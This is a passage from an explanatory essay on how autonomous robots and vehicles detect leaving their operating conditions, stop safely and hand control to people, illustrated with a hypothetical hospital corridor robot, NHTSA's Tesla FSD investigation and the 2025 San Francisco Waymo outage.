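| Distance in feature space | Camera, training data and usually the model | Raises an alarm if the features change enough | Raises an alarm if the features change enough |
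| Count of edges in the picture | Camera | Raises an alarm | Raises an alarm, but may also do so at a blank wall |
| Ambient light sensor | Power supply and computer | Raises an alarm | Raises no alarm |

Learned boundaries can also be hard to interpret. One rule that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derived from simulation data applies when the sun is low and visibility is below about 4.8 kilometres. It places a car inside its domain when vehicle lighting is at or below about 60 lux, and outside when it is brighter. The rule might come from a real effect, such as headlights reflecting off fog, or from an accident of the data. An engineer would have to find out which before relying on it, whereas a fixed limit of 110 lux is easier to check.

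For the corridor robot, the case for an independent light sensor is stronger, because a blackout is a known danger that a cheap sensor can measure directly. A learned monitor would also be useful for detecting fogged lenses and glare, provided it could only add reasons to stop. If it could overrule the light sensor, an undetected failure in the monitor would remove the sensor's protection. The makers would have to accept the monitor's false alarms as well as the light sensor's.

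### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software offers a test of self-monitoring on public roads. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver has to supervise it. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced a system to detect when the cameras' performance had degraded. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary investigation of FSD on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility.

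By the time that stage ended on 18 March 2026, the regulator had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and gave no timely warning.

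Tesla began work on an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been using it.

These findings show that self-monitoring failed in particular crashes, but not how often it fails. Crash reports omit cases in which the software warned the driver in time and the driver took over. They may also omit some crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The findings also do not show how well self-monitoring works in ordinary darkness. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks about conditions that a car cannot clear for itself, such as glare, fog and airborne dust, and notes that headlights may deal with darkness.

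The investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, is now an engineering analysis. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last step before the regulator closes a case or pushes for a recall. In the July letter, NHTSA asked for the figures that would show how well the monitoring works: counts of true and false positives and negatives, the thresholds, the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust, and the time between detecting a problem and alerting the driver. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

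NHTSA also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests support for a second type of sensor, but the letter does not reproduce the document.

The regulator also asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false alarms, and the braking they cause, in reduced visibility. It wanted to know whether those changes had affected how often the software missed a real problem. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but on 6 August NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for this question to 23 September because Tesla needed more time to find its studies of whether the changes had worked.

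## Choosing a safe response

When the light sensor detects a blackout, the corridor robot needs a response that its makers have already chosen and tested. SACE calls this the minimum risk strategy, which Hawkins and colleagues define as how a system should respond when it leaves its ODM, to minimise the safety risk. The corridor robot's strategy could be as simple as braking and then waiting. A satellite that loses contact with the ground needs a set of behaviours, called a safe mode, in which it turns its solar panels towards the sun, points its antenna at the ground and listens for commands.

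### Safe states and minimal risk conditions

The strategy should bring the robot to a safe state. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte et al., 2021) defines this as a state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. By this definition, a safe state need not be a standstill, and the corridor robot is in one while it drives normally at 200 lux.

A minimal risk condition is a narrower concept used for road vehicles. The standard SAE J3016 defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings the vehicle to that condition, such as pulling over.

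A minimal risk condition is not always a safe state, because "minimal" is relative to the options available. A car that stops in its lane on a foggy motorway with no hard shoulder may have taken the best option it had, and another car may still hit it. Stolte and colleagues point out that the risk in a minimal risk condition may exceed the accepted level, in which case the condition is not a safe state. Among the standards they reviewed, a draft of ISO 21448 treated the two terms as equivalent, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished them.

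*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* adopts the distinction and adds that a manoeuvre that takes no account of the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk", even if it happens to end well. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line, with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that straight-line braking can be unsafe. The result depends on their assumptions about the following driver, but it shows that stopping at once needs supporting evidence, like any other response.

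Standing still in a dark corridor is a minimal risk condition for the corridor robot. It is a safe state only if the makers can show that people are unlikely to trip over the robot or need the space it occupies.

### From driving on to cutting the power

The possible responses range from getting back to normal conditions to switching the motors off.

| Response | Example | The corridor robot in a blackout |
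|---|---|---|
| Return to permitted conditions | A submersible that has sunk too deep rises again | Possible only if there is a lit area nearby |
| Restore permitted conditions | The robot switches on a lamp | Possible within the lamp's reach |
| Continue in a reduced operating domain | The robot drives slowly, using sensors that need no room lighting | Impossible without another sensor |
| Slow down | A car reduces speed in fog | Shortens the stopping distance, but the detector may still miss people |
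| Stop | The robot brakes and waits | Ends the robot's movement but leaves an obstacle in the dark |
| Remove power | A machine's motors switch off | Prevents unexpected movement, but the robot cannot then move aside |

Returning to the intended operating conditions is often the safest choice, according to Hawkins and colleagues, but some conditions, such as extreme weather around a car, are beyond a robot's control. If the corridor robot has strayed into a dim side passage, it could back out over the floor it has just crossed, provided it can tell that nobody has stepped in behind it. If the whole building is dark, it may have no well-lit area to return to.

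**Switching on a lamp.** A lamp restores the light only over a limited range of distances. A lamp with an intensity of I candela gives a surface at distance d an illuminance of:

E = I / d²

To give 100 lux at 5 metres, the lamp needs 2,500 candela. The same lamp gives 1,000 lux at about 1.6 metres, so anyone nearer than that would be lit more brightly than the range validated for the detector. A stronger lamp would move both limits further away in the same proportion. The makers could use a headlamp that sends less light to nearby surfaces, but they would still have to repeat their detector tests, because a lamp on the robot casts different shadows than ceiling lamps do.

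A **reduced operating domain** is a narrower set of conditions or tasks in which a robot may continue after losing some capability. The teleoperation paper describes Colwell and colleagues' version, in which a car continues within part of its original domain after a sensor failure shortens its detection range. Stolte and colleagues call a system fail-degraded if it still does its job safely after a fault, but with reduced performance. Their example is a car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at a lower speed.

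A blackout complicates this, because darkness was never part of the corridor robot's domain. Its makers have to gather new evidence for a combination such as "any light level, at up to 0.3 m/s, with a working laser scanner", rather than take a subset of what they have already tested. They can then add that combination to the ODM, which puts a robot driving slowly through the dark inside its operating context. The excursion then lasts only the second or two the robot takes to slow to the permitted speed.

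### Stop categories

The standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop.

| Category | What the machine does | The corridor robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately, with no control over how it stops | Coasts, or skids if it has brakes that grip when the power goes off |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | Brakes at 1 m/s², then switches its motors off |
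| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | Brakes at 1 m/s², then uses its motors to hold its position |

Control during a stop matters because it determines where the robot ends up. The robot arm manufacturer Universal Robots warns in its *Glossary* that an arm can leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. A wheeled robot can also swerve off its path if one brake grips harder than the other.

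A category 2 stop lets a machine restart quickly. According to OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, it also causes less wear, and a robot may resume automatically if it can confirm that no workers are in the space. The basic corridor robot cannot confirm this in the dark, so a category 1 stop suits it better because it leaves the motors without power, and the robot cannot start moving by mistake.

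Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, the 2016 edition of the standard makes exceptions where keeping the power on prevents further hazards and the machine monitors its own standstill.

### How far the corridor robot travels

Suppose the lights fail while the corridor robot is driving at 1.5 m/s. The robot travels 0.6 metres during its 0.4-second detection delay and another 1.125 metres while braking, so it stops after about 1.7 metres and 1.9 seconds.

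That would be enough if everyone stood still. If a person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the person covers about 3.0 metres in the same 1.9 seconds. For a robot with speed v, delay t and braking deceleration a, and a person approaching at speed w, the distance that must have been clear when the lights failed is:

D = vt + v²/(2a) + w(t + v/a)

| Robot's speed | Robot travels | Time to stop | Person walks | Clear distance needed |
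|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.7 m | 1.9 s | 3.0 m | 4.8 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.9 m | 1.4 s | 2.2 m | 3.1 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.9 s | 1.4 m | 1.8 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.7 s | 1.1 m | 1.3 m |

If the person is 4 metres away when the lights fail, the robot is still moving at about 0.4 m/s when they meet. At the lower speeds, most of the clear distance is the distance the person walks before the robot stops, which the robot can shorten only by stopping sooner.

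Braking twice as hard would reduce the clear distance at 1.5 m/s from 4.8 metres to 3.0, but might throw the robot's load onto the floor. Halving the detection delay would save only about 0.6 metres. These figures hold only if the brakes perform as well in the corridor as they did in testing. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, added safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance.

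The calculation also affects how the robot should drive when the lights are on. The robot cannot look for people after a blackout, so it has to rely on what its camera last showed. Researchers in remote driving have proposed a "free corridor", a stretch of road ahead that must stay clear so that the car can brake within it if it loses its connection. The robot could do the same by driving at 1.5 m/s only while its detector finds nobody within 4.8 metres. With someone 3 metres ahead, it would slow to just under 1 m/s. This protects only people the camera could see before the lights failed, so the robot would still have to slow down near doorways in case someone stepped out afterwards.

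### What a laser scanner changes

Suppose the makers add a safety-rated laser scanner that can detect people up to 4 metres ahead in any light and start the brakes within 0.1 seconds. At 1.5 m/s, the clear distance needed falls to 3.8 metres, because the robot no longer has to wait for its light sensor. This is within the scanner's range, so the robot can stop for an approaching person no matter when the lights fail. A scanner with a 3-metre range would give the same protection only at speeds up to about 1.2 m/s.

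The robot can now slow to 0.3 m/s and drive to a recess in the wall, out of everyone's way, which is better than stopping where it is. If the recess is 6 metres away, the trip takes about 20 seconds. At that speed the robot needs only 0.7 metres of clear distance, so the makers might have it stop whenever the scanner detects something within 1 metre.

OSHA describes a similar method for industrial robots, called speed and separation monitoring. The robot slows when a worker enters an outer zone and stops if the worker comes closer. OSHA also notes that when safety depends on a speed limit, a separate safety function should check that the robot keeps to it. If a software error let the corridor robot move at 1 m/s when it should be creeping, a 1-metre stopping zone would be much too short.

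The scanner could support a higher speed in the dark, but at 0.3 m/s a contact bumper still gives some protection to anyone outside the scanning plane.

"Safety-rated" means that the manufacturer has shown, by recognised methods, how rarely the device fails dangerously. An ordinary navigation lidar might detect people just as well, but the corridor robot's makers could not rely on it in the same way. For example, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) programmed a two-legged robot to stop when its onboard lidar detected an obstacle, but left that function out of their safety argument in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* because they had not established how reliable or how independent it was.

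### Robots that should not simply stop

A hospital cart can stop almost anywhere without falling over. For many other robots, stopping creates a hazard of its own.

A drone that switches off its motors 20 metres up hits the ground at about 20 m/s. Hovering is the closest it can come to stopping, but this uses battery power and requires the drone to measure its drift. An indoor drone that does this with a camera may lose that ability when the lights go out. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that severe weather has blown out to sea, where it has lost contact with its base and landing on water may not be appropriate. Flying back may not work either. With an airspeed of 15 m/s and a 10 m/s headwind, the drone needs ten minutes to cover 3 kilometres, and its battery may not last that long.

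Machinery standards generally assume that a machine without power is harmless, but a walking humanoid falls over when it loses power. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. They set up a small work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid, with an emergency stop, a light curtain (a set of beams that detects anyone crossing them) and a safety controller that sends the robot a stop command by radio. Using established methods, they could assess this equipment up to the point where the command left the controller. They could not get a failure rate for the robot's own response, because standing still depends on balancing software running on a computer that is not safety-rated.

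Whether a humanoid can stop safely also depends on its position when the command arrives. *Physical AI* notes that freezing in mid-stride may cause a fall. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, express this as a probability:

V(x) = the chance that a robot in state x reaches a stable stance within a time limit, without falling, colliding or exceeding a joint limit

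A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. V(x) applies only to one stopping routine. The routine Sun and colleagues used brings the robot to a standing posture with both feet on the ground and its arms raised beside its body. They ran it in simulation from many states that a real robot had passed through, and used the results to train a monitor that estimates V(x) as the robot works. When the estimate drops below the threshold, the monitor triggers the stop without waiting for anyone to press the button, while the robot still has a good chance of staying upright.

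Ding and colleagues limited the monitor to a known task in a known environment. This is a serious restriction for excursions because a wet floor or an unfamiliar slope could make a stop fail from a state that the monitor has learned to classify as safe. They also point out that the monitor gives a level of confidence, not a guarantee that a certifier could accept. Three people worked on both papers, so this is partly a criticism of their own earlier work.

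If the light on a surgical camera fails while an instrument is inside a patient, cutting power to the robotic arm holding it could make the arm sag or jerk. Locking the arm in place may not be safe either, because the patient's breathing moves tissue against the instrument. Pulling the instrument out automatically could cut something that nobody can see. The best response may be to keep the power on, hold the instrument gently enough that it moves with the tissue, and let the surgeon remove it.

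*ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems in line with regulations, would have a patient-lifting robot continue its current action to a safe intermediate point, for example by returning the patient to a supported position, before it gives up any more control. A controlled stop comes later, though power can still be cut immediately for the most serious breaches. The proposal also notes that the EU's AI Act calls for a stop procedure that halts a system "in a safe state", which is stricter than requiring only a halt.

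A glovebox arm holding a container of radioactive material must not drop it. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, a category 0 stop could cause a spill. A gripper held shut by a spring avoids this, but leaves the container hanging in the air until someone can intervene. *ARC-2* would have a robot set its load down at the nearest safe point. In the dark, the glovebox arm could do this without a camera by moving to a stored position, as long as nothing has since been placed there. Its makers could reserve an empty stand for this purpose.

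A robot that stops when the lights fail can block an escape route. The corridor robot travels about 1.7 metres before it stops. If it is 1 metre long and its front is between 0.7 and 1.7 metres from a fire door when the lights fail, it will stop in the doorway. People may then have to climb over it in the dark, and the door cannot close to hold back smoke.

With a scanner, the robot could creep the last metre or so through the doorway in about three seconds. Without one, the makers could have it enter a doorway only when the floor beyond is clear, though this would not help if the lights failed during the crossing. They could also fit a battery-powered light to make the robot visible and a handle that releases the brakes so staff can push it aside.

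The right choice depends partly on whose risk counts. Hawkins and colleagues note that the people who judge whether a risk is acceptable are often not the people who bear it. An engineer who thinks only about collisions will prefer an immediate stop, while the hospital's fire officer may prefer a robot that keeps moving slowly until the exit is clear. Because both risks fall on patients and staff, Hawkins and colleagues would have the makers record and communicate the basis for their decision.

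### A simple controller that can take over

A minimum risk strategy is of little use if the software that should carry it out has gone wrong. The corridor robot's main controller plans routes, interprets pictures and contains learned models, so its makers cannot prove much about its behaviour. Runtime assurance adds a much simpler controller, which takes over whenever a monitor cannot confirm that the main controller's commands are safe. Because the simple controller has few modes and rules, engineers can check it far more thoroughly.

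The handover has to happen while the simple controller can still succeed. The corridor robot, moving at 1.5 m/s, has to hand over while it still has enough clear floor to brake.

The Last Response Engine, from the British company D-RisQ, is a good example of the design. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, describe a version for an underwater robot that does maintenance in an enclosed pond. The robot must not hit anything or splash people and equipment beside the pond. An operator, either a person or a navigation system, requests a speed and heading. The engine sits between the operator and the autopilot, which takes instructions only from the engine.

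```
operator  -->  Last Response Engine  -->  autopilot  -->  thrusters
                        ^
                        |
                 sensor readings
```

The engine has four modes.

| Mode | When it applies | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator control | The operator is in charge | Passes the operator's requests to the autopilot |
| Main operating | The robot is working autonomously with no obstacle close by | Allows maximum speed |
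| High caution | The robot is getting close to an obstacle | Reduces speed to 0.1 m/s |
| Collision avoidance | The engine predicts a collision | Steers away from the obstacle |

The engine also allows autonomous work to start only if the robot is moving at no more than 0.1 m/s, more than 7.5 metres from any moving obstacle and more than 0.3 metres from any fixed one. The robot must also be outside the exclusion zones, which include the water next to the pond wall and just below the surface.

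An earlier version protected a C-Worker 5 survey boat. In *Towards Deductive Verification of Control Algorithms for Autonomous Marine Vehicles* (2020), Foster, Gleirscher and Calinescu calculated the boat's safe braking distance from its mass, its available force and the square of its speed, the same relationship as the corridor robot's v²/(2a). They multiplied this distance by a safety margin to allow for errors in the model. A margin of 1.5 would raise the corridor robot's braking distance from 1.125 metres to about 1.7 metres, before adding the distance it travels during the detection delay.

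The engine is simple enough to verify formally, but the published proofs cover less than the word "verified" might suggest. For the boat, Foster and colleagues considered only fixed obstacles, left out wind and water resistance, and had not yet specified what the boat would do in collision avoidance mode. For the underwater robot, Wei and colleagues argue that when the engine detects a fixed obstacle close by, it commands the autopilot to slow to 0.1 m/s. They support this with a model of the engine's modes and a proof that the model cannot get stuck, but leave tests of the real software for later. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) has since used the underwater robot as a case study in generating system models automatically, but it adds no evidence of how the robot behaves in water.

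The condition "when the engine detects" is a more basic limit. The engine fills its register of obstacles from sensor readings. If the sensors cannot detect a wall, the wall never enters the register, and the engine allows maximum speed. The robot can then drive into the wall even though every proof about the engine is correct. Wei and colleagues' safety argument explicitly makes the claim about slowing down conditional on a separate claim about the sensors.

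One rule in the boat's controller could make a blinded sensor more dangerous. The boat leaves high caution mode and returns to maximum speed when every obstacle in the register is more than a set distance away. This condition is automatically true when the register is empty. If obstacles disappeared from the register because the sensors had stopped detecting them, a boat that had slowed down for those obstacles would speed up.

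The corridor robot would have the same weakness if its simple controller relied on the camera-based person detector, because the controller would not brake if the detector returned an empty list. The teleoperation paper describes a similar problem in remote driving. A car may call a remote operator because its own driving system cannot handle roadworks, and if the connection then drops, the car falls back on that same system. The paper proposes allowing remote driving only where the car can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection, and using a dedicated system for that manoeuvre.

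For the corridor robot, the equivalent is a simple controller that takes its inputs from the light sensor, the laser scanner and the bumper, not the camera. It should limit the robot to 0.3 m/s unless it has a recent light reading within the permitted range and a recent scan showing a clear path, rather than brake only when it receives a report of a person. A missing reading would then slow the robot down. The robot could still travel at full speed with a fogged camera lens at 200 lux, when only the scanner would be left to detect people, so the makers would have to decide whether the scanner is good enough for that or whether the camera needs its own monitor.

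## Handing control to a person and resuming work

Once the corridor robot has stopped in the dark, a person has to move it aside, and someone has to decide when it may drive again. Hawkins and colleagues analyse such changes of control using four states, defined by whether a robot is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its ODM.

| | Inside the ODM | Outside the ODM |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | State 1: it drives normally at 200 lux | State 2: it is still driving itself after the lights fail |
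| Not autonomous | State 3: a porter pushes it along a lit corridor | State 4: it stands in the dark with its motors off, or a porter pushes it |

The model has no separate state for a stationary robot. In the table, a robot with its motors off counts as non-autonomous because its decisions cannot move it.

Each state can change into any of the other three, which gives 12 possible transitions, and the makers have to consider how each could go wrong. Hawkins and colleagues expect most of them to be safe. Moving from state 1 to state 2 raises the risk. Moving from state 1 to state 3 or 4 is safe only if someone takes over successfully and in time. Moving from state 3 or 4 to state 2 means starting autonomous operation outside the ODM, which should never happen.

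### A blackout, step by step

Suppose the lights fail for ten minutes while the corridor robot is driving at full speed.

| Time after the lights fail | Event | State |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The light drops from 200 lux to 1 | 1 → 2 |
| 0.4 s | The robot detects the blackout and starts braking | 2 |
| 1.9 s | It stops and switches off its motors | 2 → 4 |
| 6 minutes | A porter arrives with a torch and pushes it against the wall | 4 |
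| 10 minutes | The lights return | 4 → 3 |
| 12 minutes | The porter checks the area and restarts the robot | 3 → 1 |

The robot cannot go directly from state 1 to state 4, because the light changes before the robot can react. Its makers can only shorten the 1.9 seconds in between. If the light sensor took 20 readings a second instead of ten, the detection delay would fall to 0.25 seconds. Braking twice as hard would cut the braking time to 0.75 seconds, for a total of one second.

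The robot can park before a planned change if it has notice. For example, if the hospital dims the corridor at 10 pm and its lighting system sends advance notice, the robot can park at 9:59. It then moves from state 1 to state 3, and to state 4 when the lamps dim, without driving itself outside its ODM.

Some robots leave and re-enter their operating conditions repeatedly. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that can navigate itself only where the channel is wide enough. Where the width varies, the ship may keep control in a channel that is too narrow, or give up control in a wide channel when the crew is not ready. A route through wider channels would need fewer handovers. The corridor robot could also take a longer route to avoid dim passages.

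### How long a person needs

Hawkins and colleagues list five problems with handing control to a person: the time it takes, the difficulty of monitoring, loss of competence, mistaken override and unclear authority. They cite a figure of around 35 seconds for a driver to stabilise a car's steering.

The figure comes from *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), a driving-simulator experiment in which an automated system drove experienced drivers along a motorway at up to 70 mph. The system switched itself off every six minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. The researchers measured steering and lane position in five-second intervals over the next minute.

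The drivers made few steering corrections for about ten seconds, then many in quick succession. Their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre. The sample was small. The experiment was completed by 46 people, but the published statistics imply that the steering analysis used 24 of them and the lane-position analysis used 20.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found much shorter takeover times, with means that ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. These figures are compatible with the longer ones because drivers can take over before they regain steady control. A driver can touch the controls quickly and still carry out a poorly coordinated manoeuvre (*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, 2026).

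Both kinds of figure come from people sitting in the vehicle, usually with a clear view of the road, so neither can serve as a time limit for a hospital porter or a remote operator. But even 2.72 seconds is longer than the 1.9 seconds the corridor robot takes to detect a blackout and stop. A person cannot help in that time, so the robot has to stop by itself and hand over control once it is stationary. The operator can then take 35 seconds or longer to understand the situation while the robot stays still.

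### Attention, skill and authority

Watching a machine that rarely needs help is dull, and people do it badly. Long periods of automated driving can also make drivers sleepy. Forcing them to look at the road may not solve this. In the Leeds simulator, the system switched off when drivers looked away, and by the third time about half of them had learned to keep it on by facing forwards. The system measured the direction of their head and eyes, not whether they were following the traffic.

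Operators also lose skills they seldom use, and a robot tends to hand over control in unusually difficult conditions. Someone who takes over a corridor robot twice a year may do so both times in a dark building with an alarm sounding. The hospital could prepare staff by holding drills with the corridor lights off.

A mistaken override happens when an operator misunderstands what a robot is doing and makes its situation worse. Suppose the corridor robot has a laser scanner and has stopped because someone is sitting on the floor. The operator sees only a black picture, assumes the robot is stuck and orders it forward. The robot's makers would have to decide whether the robot should obey such an order.

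*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven US autonomous vehicle companies, records the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. It also describes a case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. One case does not give a failure rate, but it shows that a vehicle able to reject bad advice may still follow it.

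Authority is unclear when the person and the robot could each operate as if the other were in control. If the lights come back on while a porter is pushing the corridor robot, its motors might start. A switch in the handle could prevent this by keeping the motors off until the porter deliberately gives control back. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle. This restriction makes it clearer who may act, but leaves fewer people able to do so in a crisis.

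### When the operator's screen is dark

A remote operator can either advise the vehicle while it continues to drive itself (remote assistance) or steer and brake it (remote driving). Most robotaxi companies use remote assistance, though Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

Connection delay limits what remote operators can do. Waymo (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no established limit for remote assistance. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

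Delay matters less when the robot moves slowly. In 250 milliseconds, the corridor robot travels about 38 centimetres at full speed and less than 8 centimetres at 0.3 m/s. In a blackout, the operator's view is a more serious problem than delay, because it comes from the same camera that has just become useless to the robot.

| What the operator could do | What has to be working | Limit |
|---|---|---|
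| Look through the camera | Network and enough light | The picture may be black |
| Switch on a lamp and look again | Network and lamp | The operator sees only what the lamp reaches |
| Look at a laser scan | Network and scanner | A single plane may show a person's legs as two small marks |
| Look at the last picture before the blackout | Network and stored images | People have moved since |
| Telephone the ward | A telephone with backup power | Staff may be busy with patients |
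| Send a porter | A way to reach the porter | The porter may take several minutes |

Only the last two give the operator a view that does not depend on the robot. A nurse in the corridor with a torch can see more of it than a remote operator whose screen is black, so the robot should carry simple instructions for releasing its brakes.

If the power cut has also disabled the wireless network, the operator cannot do any of the first four. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* cites BSI Flex 1886, a British standard that requires remotely operated vehicles to be able to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre on their own when the connection fails. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they cannot reach an operator in time. The office notes that this assumes the car can get to the roadside without advice.

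### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic signals went dark across the city, where Waymo was running a large fleet of driverless taxis.

Waymo's cars could still detect their surroundings during the outage, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. This suggests that dark signals were within their intended operating conditions, so the outage may not have been an excursion. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote operator that it was safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledges that the resulting delays added to congestion.

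Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing drivers to swerve around them. During the peak of the outage, there were 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to go and move the car. Waymo suspended the service shortly before 6 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

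The backlog also affected the emergency services. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a city dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's first-responder hotline. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transport authority's account of a city hearing, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to hotline calls.

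### When every robot asks at once

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one person for every 43 cars, which may be enough if the cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need help at once.

Suppose a hospital has 20 corridor robots and two remote operators, and each robot needs help 1% of the time. If the robots need help independently, more than two will need it at once only about 0.1% of the time. But when the lights fail throughout the building, all 20 call for help within seconds. If each call takes three minutes, waiting times depend on the number of operators as follows.

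| Operators | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 5 | 4.5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 10 | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes |

Hiring ten operators for a rare event would be expensive. The hospital could instead let an operator give one answer for several robots at once. If the 20 robots were spread over four wards and an operator could deal with a whole ward in one three-minute call, two operators would finish in six minutes. The operators should also deal with robots in fire doorways before those parked against a wall, and keep a separate telephone line for staff.

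Waymo's changes after the outage follow some of the same principles. The company gave its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively, which should reduce requests. By the hearing in March 2026, it had also revised its response to outages and its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and introduced a system for prioritising problems. It declined to say how many extra staff it had for surges.

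Sending fewer confirmation requests shortens queues but also reduces human checking. Waymo said its cars had crossed the 7,000 dark intersections without incident. If those crossings were independent, the result would suggest, with 95% confidence, an incident rate below about one in 2,300 crossings. But operators had confirmed some of the crossings, so the figure does not measure how safely the cars would cross without that help.

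After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked California for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A state law that took effect that month requires that first responders can reach a human operator by telephone within 30 seconds. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo tracked a storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing the service, although one car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down. A smaller fleet makes fewer requests, but a company can reduce its fleet in advance only for events it can forecast, which excludes a substation fire.

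### Starting again

In the four-state model, a robot can go from state 4 directly to state 1 if the lights return and it immediately starts driving. Hawkins and colleagues class this as a normal transition that should be safe. For the corridor robot, passing through state 3 would be safer because it separates the return of the light from the decision to drive.

During a ten-minute blackout, a nurse might put a tray on the stationary robot, or a patient might sit down against its side, where the forward-facing camera cannot see them. If the robot sets off as soon as its light sensor registers enough light, it could injure someone even though its detector is working correctly.

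The porter should not judge by eye whether the light is sufficient, because after ten minutes in the dark a person's eyes have adapted and 60 lux may seem bright. The robot's sensor can measure the light, but only where the robot stands, so the porter should check that the lamps are on along the route before restarting the robot. The porter should also check that nobody is touching the robot or sitting beside it.

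The robot also needs to establish where it is. If the porter pushed it 3 metres while its wheel sensors had no power, its stored position would be wrong by 3 metres. If the doors are also 3 metres apart and carry identical markers, the robot could match its camera image to the wrong door, which would appear to confirm the old position. A unique code on each marker would prevent this.

The robot also needs an accurate heading. A 5-degree error would put it about 87 centimetres to one side after 10 metres, which could take it into a wall or a row of chairs. Before moving, it should compare at least two markers with its map. A position from its navigation software is not enough, because some such software gives one even for black images. If the robot cannot find enough markers, the porter can push it to its charging dock, whose position and direction the robot has stored.

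Some systems set conditions for returning control. In the Leeds simulator, the automation came back on only after a minute of manual driving, and only if the car was near the centre of its lane and moving little sideways. According to the teleoperation paper, a remote operator of an autonomous vehicle on German roads must assess the situation after a minimal risk manoeuvre.

If a person must approve every restart, a robot stuck in a fire doorway stays there until someone arrives. The makers might allow an automatic restart after the light dips for only a second or two, because people have had little time to settle beside the robot. The light would first have to stay above the stricter threshold for resuming. After a longer blackout, a porter would have to approve the restart. The porter could restart the robots one at a time, beginning with those in doorways, so that 20 machines do not all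 start moving when the lights return.

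## Foreseeing and testing excursions

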